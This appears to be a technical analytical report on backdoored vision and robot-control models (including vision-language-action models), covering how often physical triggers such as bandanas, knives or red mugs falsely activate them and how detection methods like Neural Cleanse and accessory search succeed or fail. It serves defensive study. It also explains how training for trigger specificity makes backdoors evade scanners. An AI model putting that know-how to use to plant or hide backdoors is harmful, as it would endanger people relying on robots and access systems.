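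|---|---:|---:|
| One frame | 3,600 | Almost 100% |
| 1 second | 60 | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 6% |
| 1 minute | 1 | 1% |

The average is 36 false frames per minute in every row. Correlation between frames makes false activations rarer but longer, which makes them harder for the owner to filter out. For example, a system could act only when ten consecutive frames agree. This rule would remove practically all false activations if frames were independent, but none if they came in runs of one second.

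The umbrella videos are probably closer to the second case, since a person takes time to move an umbrella across the boundary. The 90 or so false frames in the worst video would last 1.5 seconds if they were consecutive. They could also be separate flickers, and we can't tell which from the published rates.

A rate per frame also depends on how long the camera films uneventful scenes. If the person in the third video had stood still for another minute with the umbrella closed, and the backdoor had stayed off, the same detector's rate would have fallen from 11% to about 2%. Counting the umbrella's boundary crossings, and how many of them cause a false activation, would avoid this problem.

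### Knives and vases in simulated homes

Zhan and colleagues measured false activation over whole tasks instead of single frames. Their models, which are closely related to vision-language-action models, choose one action at a time, such as picking up an object, and receive a new picture after each action. A task counts as a false activation if the backdoor activates falsely at any step.

The researchers first trained the models on a mix of ordinary tasks and examples of the attack. They then used pairs of pictures from the same moment of the same task, one with the object and one without it, to teach the models to respond correctly to each. The table also shows how many ordinary tasks the models completed, compared with models trained only on ordinary tasks.

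| Model and trigger | False triggering, before paired training | False triggering, after | Tasks completed, no backdoor | Tasks completed, before paired training | Tasks completed, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 7.0% | 0.0% | 17% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 22.5% | 0.0% | 32% | 17% | 34% |
| InternVL3, knife | 50.0% | 0.0% | 19% | 11% | 23% |
| InternVL3, vase | 81.3% | 0.0% | 24% | 16% | 26% |
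| GPT-4o, knife | 10.0% | Not trained | 27% | 23% | Not trained |
| GPT-4o, vase | 19.5% | Not trained | 36% | 14% | Not trained |

GPT-4o never received the second stage, because OpenAI's training service did not support it with pictures.

The high rates before paired training partly reflect accumulation. If a task takes 20 steps and each step is an independent chance, a rate of 50% per task corresponds to only

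$$1 - 0.5^{1/20} \approx 3.4\%$$

per step. A model with a rate that low might look quite specific in a test on single pictures.

The zeros after paired training are impressive, but they come from only 100 scenarios without a trigger in each of the two simulators, so a true rate of about 3% per task remains possible. At that rate, a household robot that did 20 tasks a day would misbehave on just under half of days. The number of scenarios is also slightly uncertain, because rates such as 22.5% and 81.3% cannot come from exactly 100 runs.

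Retraining with other bandanas had left open whether a narrower backdoor would miss its real trigger more often. After paired training, the attack succeeded more often in all four cases. For Qwen2-VL, for example, the success rate in scenarios with a knife rose from 48% to 78%. But the comparison pictures in the simulated homes contained no trigger object. Telling a kitchen with a knife from the same kitchen without one is easier than telling one knife from another, so the backdoor could still become less reliable if the comparison pictures showed look-alikes.

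The specificity seems to come from the paired pictures. When Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL only the second stage, the model again had no false activations in scenes without a knife. However, it completed only 3% or 4% of its ordinary tasks, and the attack succeeded less often than after both stages.

The trained backdoor also responds to knives in places where the training pictures never showed them. It activated 92.3% of the time when the researchers put knives in bathrooms, gardens, garages, supermarkets and hallways. This would be useful to an attacker, but most kitchens contain a knife, so a household robot with this backdoor would probably reveal it on its first day of use.

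### Mugs that share the trigger's colour or shape

Removing the knife doesn't show how a robot would react to a spatula. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated robots react to objects other than the trigger, a red mug. They put the backdoor into finished models by changing a small number of stored parameters, without retraining. The backdoor makes the robot fail at its task, so a high success rate with another object on the table suggests that the backdoor stayed off.

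The researchers tried mugs in seven colours, upright and upside down, at several rotations. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over the rotations, and whether they had also used that colour when they made the backdoor.

| Mug | Lowest task success | Highest task success | Used in making the backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Red, the trigger | 0% | 2% | Yes |
| Orange | 65% | 83% | Yes |
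| Purple | 81% | 94% | No |
| Yellow | 92% | 98% | Yes |
| Green | 94% | 98% | Yes |
| Blue | 95% | 99% | Yes |
| Cyan | 97% | 99% | No |

The two colours closest to red caused the most failures. Orange caused the most of all, although the researchers had used orange mugs as examples that should not activate the backdoor. Cyan caused almost no failures, even without such examples. For this backdoor, similarity to the trigger evidently mattered more than whether the colour had appeared before. Zhao and colleagues also think the orange mugs may have activated the backdoor.

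The untampered model completed about 98% of its tasks across all the scenes with distractor objects. The altered model's worst result with orange mugs was about 33 percentage points below that average. The altered model's own average was 93%, which almost completely hides the drop with orange mugs.

Red objects of other shapes caused fewer problems than orange mugs. The robot succeeded 81% to 100% of the time with the red objects on the table. The researchers then split the colour and shape between two objects, putting a blue mug next to a red capsule or a red box. The robot still succeeded about 95% of the time, so the backdoor appears to need both features in the same object.

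Extra objects can make a robot fail more often even without a backdoor. In a set of longer tasks, one untampered model succeeded 95% of the time on a clear table and 77% with distractors. The backdoored version succeeded 71% of the time with distractors. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 6 points of the 24-point drop from the untampered model's clear-table result.

Task success is still an indirect measure of false activation, because it misses cases where the robot recovers from a brief disturbance and finishes the task. Something similar seems to have happened in the simulated homes. InternVL3 activated falsely in 81.3% of tasks without a vase, yet it completed 16% of its tasks, compared with 24% for the model without a backdoor. If every false activation had ruined the task, InternVL3 would have had to complete nearly all of the remaining 19%, which is implausible for a model that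 normally completes about a quarter of its tasks. The success rates for the mugs may therefore understate how often the backdoor switched on.

Requiring two signs together doesn't always make a backdoor specific. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tested a backdoor designed to need both a signal in the robot's reported arm position and a digital pattern on the camera picture. In recordings of a sorting task, the complete trigger worked on 79% of frames and a partial trigger on none. In recordings of a robot placing a toy brick in a box, the complete trigger worked on 43% and a partial one on 46%, so the second sign was not needed. In both cases, training had included correctly labelled examples with only one sign. Both models scored 100% on ordinary frames, so that test did not reveal the difference.

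### A cup, a bottle and a popcorn container

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used three different objects as triggers in simulation. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with a cup or a wine bottle and 98.9% of the time with a popcorn container. The paper concludes that the attack is "robust to variations in trigger shape". This could mean that a backdoor can be trained with any of these objects, or that a backdoor trained with one object is also activated by others.

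The researchers probably trained a separate model for each of the three objects, since the 98.9% for the popcorn container is identical to the result they report elsewhere for a model trained with that container as its only trigger. If so, the experiment shows that many objects can serve as triggers, but not that a backdoor trained on one of them generalises to the others. If one model had responded to all three, its backdoor would be extremely unspecific.

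Testing each of the three models with each of the three objects would settle the question. Of the nine combinations, the published results presumably cover the three in which the object matches the model. The other six would measure false activation and need no further training. A cup and a bottle are more alike than a bottle and a popcorn container, so the results could also show whether similarity matters for shape, as it seems to for the colour of mugs.

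Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, using a blue cube and a phrase in the instruction together as the trigger. The arm carried out the attacker's movements in 50% of trials with the trigger and completed the task in 60% of ordinary trials. At most 40% of the ordinary trials could have been false activations, and the true share is probably far lower, because robot arms fail for many other reasons. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with attacks that only make a robot fail, because it is hard to tell whether the backdoor or the model's own limitations caused the failure.

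### Real cameras and door cameras

Few of these tests used both a real camera and inputs close to the trigger.

| Study | Pictures | Unintended inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *CIS-BA* | Phone video of real people | Umbrella outside the required position |
| Zhan and colleagues | Simulated homes | Scenes without the object |
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated robot tasks | Other mugs and other red objects |
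| Syeda and Elmahallawy | Recorded robot frames, digital pattern | One of two required signs |
| Li and colleagues, *AttackVLA* | Simulation and a real robot arm | Ordinary tasks without the trigger |

Traffic signs would suit such a test. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a red heart in fluorescent ink as the trigger, which appears on a sign only under ultraviolet light. They photographed real signs with a phone, and the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time. They chose the heart because many signs already carry brightly coloured graffiti that resembles glowing ink. This makes the trigger inconspicuous, but some signs may already carry graffiti that looks like it. Yuan and colleagues report that the backdoor barely affected accuracy on ordinary signs. In their main results, they give no separate rate for signs with other graffiti, where false activation would be most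 likely.

Simulation makes it easy to change only the colour of a mug, but it may make the backdoor seem more specific than it would be with real objects. A real orange mug can look redder under a warm lamp than in daylight, and a camera's colour correction can shift its colour further. The simulated robot mostly distinguished orange from red, but the difference between those colours would then be smaller on some days than on others.

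For classifiers, the arithmetic of frames carries over most directly. Suppose the door system examines ten frames a second, a visitor stands in front of it for three seconds, and the door opens if any frame receives the name "Ruth". With a false activation rate of 1% and independent frames, the system would misidentify

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

of visitors, or 520 of the 2,000 who come each day. If all 30 frames of a visitor always agreed, it would misidentify only 20.

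The cause of the false activation should determine which figure is closer. A visitor wears the same headband in every frame, so a system that mistakes it for the bandana will probably do so for most of the visit, and the rates from single photographs should change little. Camera noise and motion blur differ from frame to frame, so a small rate of false activation from either could grow considerably over three seconds. Turning the head may have an intermediate effect, because it changes how much of the headband is visible. Filming volunteers wearing the 26 accessories as they walked up to a door would show how long each kind of mistake lasts.

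## Using false activation to find a backdoor

A headband that makes the door system misidentify its wearer as Ruth exposes the backdoor only if somebody notices the mistake. Wenger and colleagues argue that such mistakes could make a model's owner suspicious, perhaps before the model goes into use, and prompt a search for the backdoor. They measured how often accessories activate a backdoor, but not whether an owner would notice. To notice the errors, the owner would need pictures of people wearing accessories, a record of who was in each picture, and something to compare the errors with.

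### What an owner would have to notice

An access log normally contains a name and a time. When the system mistakes a visitor for Ruth, the log shows what looks like an ordinary entry by Ruth. The visitor has little reason to complain, because the door opened.

At the office where look-alikes activate the backdoor 50 times a day, the log would show Ruth entering far too often. If it happened once a week, someone would have to compare her entries with her working days or check stored photographs against the recorded names. The best clue is that the errors share a name. Suppose a reviewer finds three mistakes in a system with 500 names. If ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the 499 wrong names, the chance that all three agree would be

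$$\left(\frac{1}{499}\right)^2 \approx 0.000004$$

Real mistakes are not spread evenly. A clean model, for example, confused people in sunglasses with a target who wore eyeglasses. Three matching errors are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that a model has a backdoor.

The reviewed pictures also have to contain something that activates the backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues considered looking for errors that lean towards one class, but found that this consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic sign classifier. Its trigger was a white square, chosen because it did not occur naturally in the pictures, so the ordinary test pictures probably contained little that resembled it.

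### Trying accessories on the model

A tester can look for a backdoor by pasting accessories onto ordinary photographs and checking whether any accessory pushes the model towards one name. Raj, Pal and Arora tried this in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. They trained 50 models, each with a different accessory as its trigger, to recognise 1,283 people from YouTube videos. The accessories were sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches in various colours and shapes. Each training set of almost 600,000 pictures included 500 poisoned ones.

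The tester's set contained images of 50 other accessories from the internet. These were similar to the attacker's accessories but not the same. For example, if one set had a pair of red sunglasses, the other had a different model of red sunglasses.

The simplest search pastes every accessory onto the photographs at many positions and sizes. To save time, the researchers first calculated a rough pattern v that pushes pictures towards the suspected target y_t:

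$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(x+v), y_t) + \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \|v\|_1\big]$$

The first term penalises answers other than the target. TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which discourages scattered dots, and the last term keeps the pattern small. The two λ values set the strength of these penalties. The resulting pattern doesn't have to look like a real object. The program then finds where each accessory best matches the pattern, pastes the accessory there and counts how many photographs the classifier labels as the target.

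| Search | Models in which the best accessory worked on over 80% of pictures | Models with an accessory of the right type and colour among the top five |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guided by the calculated pattern | 92% | 74% |
| Trying every accessory at many positions | 82% | 56% |

In the first row, 46 of the 50 models responded strongly to one of the tester's accessories, but only 37 had an accessory of the right type and colour among the top five. So in at least nine models, the search found an accessory that worked but no close match to the real trigger. Raj and colleagues describe these extra accessories as triggers the attacker introduced by accident.

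Loose triggers help the search because a backdoor that responded only to the attacker's own sunglasses would not react to the tester's pair. The researchers gave the program the target name, and it chose the most effective of 50 accessories in its best position, so the 92% is not a false activation rate for accessories in general.

Without that information, the program has to repeat the search for every name. Raj and colleagues did this with ten clean and ten backdoored models, and flagged a model as suspicious if any accessory pushed at least 80% of pictures towards one name. Over ten repetitions, they flagged an average of 94% of the backdoored models and half of the clean ones. The 50 accessories and 1,283 names make 64,150 combinations, and a clean model is flagged if just one of them reaches the 80% threshold. The researchers attribute the false alarms to unintended backdoors, which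 are natural shortcuts that a clean model can learn.

This many false alarms would be a serious problem if backdoors were rare. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. It would flag about nine of the ten, along with 495 of the 990 clean models, so about 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored. A positive result would still give the company a specific accessory and name to test with real people.

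The paper cites nothing newer than 2020. In its experiment, both the attacker and the defender pasted images of accessories onto photographs instead of photographing people wearing them. Repeating the experiment with real hats and glasses would show whether the search still works when the trigger varies from one photograph to the next.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse needs no collection of accessories. For each class, a program searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model assign nearly every picture to that class. If Ruth is the target, the patch for "Ruth" should be much smaller than the patches for other names, because the backdoor provides a short cut. The program measures how unusual each patch size s is with an anomaly index:

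$$\text{index}_c = \frac{|s_c - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_k |s_k - \operatorname{median}(s)|}$$

An unusually small patch with an index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor. Suppose the median patch size is 100 pixels and the median distance from that size is 8 pixels. A 40-pixel patch for Ruth would have an index of about 5 and count as evidence, but an 80-pixel patch would have an index of 1.7 and would not.

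A wide range of working triggers also helps here, because the program only has to find the smallest one. In one face recognition model, the attacker's square covered 576 pixels and the reconstructed patch about 171. In another, which a different team had backdoored by targeting particular neurons, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstructed patch 311. That patch also appeared in a different part of the picture and looked nothing like the original. Wang, Yao and colleagues concluded that this backdoor responds to a wider range of triggers than the attacker planned.

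Noise tolerance helps in a similar way. Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), reconstructed triggers from only one ordinary picture. They replaced the model's output F with an average over noisy copies of the picture:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x + \delta_i)$$

Here each δ_i is a different sample of random noise and N is 40. The program then changes the picture step by step to raise the target's average probability. Changes that depend on exact pixel values tend to cancel out, leaving a trigger that still works when noise is added.

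On four models with digital patches, the reconstructed patterns worked on 88% to almost 100% of pictures. Neural Cleanse, which normally uses many pictures, reached at most 16% when it had only one. When the method first cleaned the noisy copies, the original triggers survived less well, and the reconstructed patterns worked only 72% to 94% of the time. The researchers infer that the better a trigger survives the noise, the easier it is to reconstruct.

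Both methods can fail because of the search rather than the model. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), showed that Neural Cleanse often gets stuck because it adjusts a patch's position and colours at the same time. In a clean ImageNet model, Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels to turn turtles into kangaroos and succeeded on 28% of them. Their own search changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%.

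Clean models also contain effective patterns, and these can cause false alarms. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 names in a model that recognised 1,283 people. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a pattern for the class "airplane" that resembled an aeroplane, although nobody had poisoned that class. It proposes repairing the model and comparing how the pattern works before and after. The repaired model serves as a substitute for the clean model that a customer cannot train.

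### Why these methods miss bandanas and sunglasses

Wenger and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and three other methods on their physical triggers. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering search the training pictures for ones that produce unusual responses inside the network. Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers, while Activation Clustering groups similar responses. STRIP checks pictures as they arrive, blending each one with other photographs and flagging it if the model keeps giving the same answer.

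| Trigger | Models flagged by Neural Cleanse | Poisoned pictures found by Spectral Signatures | Poisoned pictures found by Activation Clustering | Trigger pictures found by STRIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
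| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

If each trigger had one model per target, Neural Cleanse flagged ten of 60 models. Finding 40% of the poisoned pictures was not much use either, because attack success fell by less than two percentage points when the researchers deleted the pictures that Spectral Signatures had found and retrained. Activation Clustering also had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%. If that is the share of clean pictures flagged, the method did no better than random selection.

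Neural Cleanse missed the bandana backdoor, even though many accessories activated it. The program looks for one small patch that works in the same place on every photograph. Hats and headbands probably resemble the bandana in the network's features rather than in their pixels. Many such objects can therefore activate the backdoor even when no unusually small patch does.

Trigger size may matter too. On traffic signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues could no longer detect a square once it covered more than about 19% of the picture, because the reconstructed patch became as large as those for other classes. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture when the model had 1,283 names to choose from, but only up to 18% when it had ten handwritten digits. Wenger and colleagues' models had only ten names, so a bandana may have been too large to detect. Size cannot be the whole explanation,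 though, because Neural Cleanse also missed the small tattoos.

Methods that examine the network's internal responses have a related problem. Wenger and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the network's responses to pictures with and without a physical trigger, where 1 would mean the responses rise and fall together perfectly. This fits their view that the network already has features for real objects. If so, the network responds to both the headband and the bandana as ordinary headwear, which would explain why the headband activates the backdoor and why the bandana is hard to detect.

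Other researchers have criticised the same assumptions. Abbasi and colleagues discuss a group of defences that expect a compact trigger in one place. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), argue that methods that look for a fixed pattern of pixels miss triggers that exist only in the network's features.

Newer reviews give little reason to think the problem is solved. *SoK* (2025) examined 183 backdoor defences and found that over 73% had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and that good results on such simple datasets did not carry over to more realistic ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, calls trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, but also computationally expensive. Neither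 review establishes how well current methods find a bandana. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found only one new detection method tested on this kind of trigger, the accessory search.

### When the trigger is more specific

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by making its trigger more specific. Seven defences struggled with the more exclusive backdoors that Qiu and colleagues trained, because these defences rely on altered versions of the trigger also activating the backdoor.

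The accessory search shows a similar effect. Raj and colleagues trained ten models to respond only when two accessories, such as a hat and a bow tie, appeared together. The two together activated the backdoor on 99.95% of pictures, and one alone did on 1.2%. Trying combinations directly found a pair that worked on over 80% of pictures in only one of the ten models. The guided search found such a pair in eight, although it rarely identified the right types and colours.

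Whether this makes the backdoor less reliable depends on what the model learns to ignore. Sun and Kolter trained two backdoors to ignore noisy copies of the trigger. Attack success without noise fell from 99% to 93% for the first and from 80% to 46% for the second. For the first, success on the noise-averaged model also fell from 95% to 60%, yet a pattern reconstructed from one picture still worked 89% of the time. The attacker lost a good deal of reliability, and the backdoor remained fairly easy to detect. A physical trigger would lose more reliability because its pixels change with every photograph.

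Learning to ignore other objects seems to reduce a backdoor's reliability much less. In Wenger and colleagues' study, training photographs of people in eyeglasses made the sunglasses backdoor specific, and the trigger pair still activated it reliably. The better version of the counter-argument is therefore that a backdoor can be so specific that a tester misses it after trying many other pairs of sunglasses, yet still be reliable for the attacker.

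### How many photographs an audit needs

Suppose a tester photographs employees in various accessories and runs the pictures through the door system. If each picture activates the backdoor with probability p, independently of the others, the number of pictures needed for a 95% chance of at least one false activation is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A single picture mislabeled "Ruth" would look like an ordinary mistake, so a tester who doesn't know the target should look for the same wrong name several times. The last column gives the number of pictures needed for a 95% chance of at least three false activations.

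| False activation rate | Pictures for at least one | Pictures for at least three |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

The sunglasses backdoor's false activation rate averaged 20% across the 26 accessories, so 30 pictures would probably be enough to raise suspicion. The bandana backdoor would take fewer. Other sunglasses would be a poor choice for finding the sunglasses backdoor, because only one pair in 15 had any effect. Even if that pair activated the backdoor for everyone who wore it, the average would be under 7%, and the tester would need 44 or more different pairs for a 95% chance of even one false activation.

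These figures assume a different accessory and a different person in every picture. Reusing accessories on several people saves effort only if the backdoor's response depends on the wearer. The next table shows how many accessories give a 95% chance of at least one false activation in cases that all average 20% but reach that average in different ways. It assumes that results for different wearers of the same accessory are independent.

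| How the 20% average arises | One wearer each | Three wearers each | Ten wearers each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every accessory works on 20% of people | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 40% of accessories work on half of people | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| 20% of accessories work on everyone | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In the last row, photographing ten people in each accessory takes 140 pictures but gives the same chance as 14 would. A few people's faces may instead make the model answer "Ruth" whatever they wear, in which case photographing the same person in more accessories doesn't improve the chance. A tester who doesn't know which case applies should vary both the accessories and the people.

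The choice of accessories matters as much as their number. Five hats could be enough to activate a bandana backdoor, while thirty necklaces might never do so. A sensible first audit would include accessories worn on the head, over the eyes and over the mouth, in several colours, as well as photos of each person without them. If the classifier gives several people the same wrong name, the tester can test those accessories on a comparison model and check whether the person with that name often wears something similar.

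When the false activation rate is near 1%, a photo session is impractical, but the system can collect pictures of visitors instead. If 100 different people wearing look-alikes of the trigger passed the door each day, it would collect 628 such pictures within a week, though someone would still have to compare the faces with the names the system gave them. Reese and colleagues recommend monitoring models for unusual behaviour after deployment as well as testing them beforehand.
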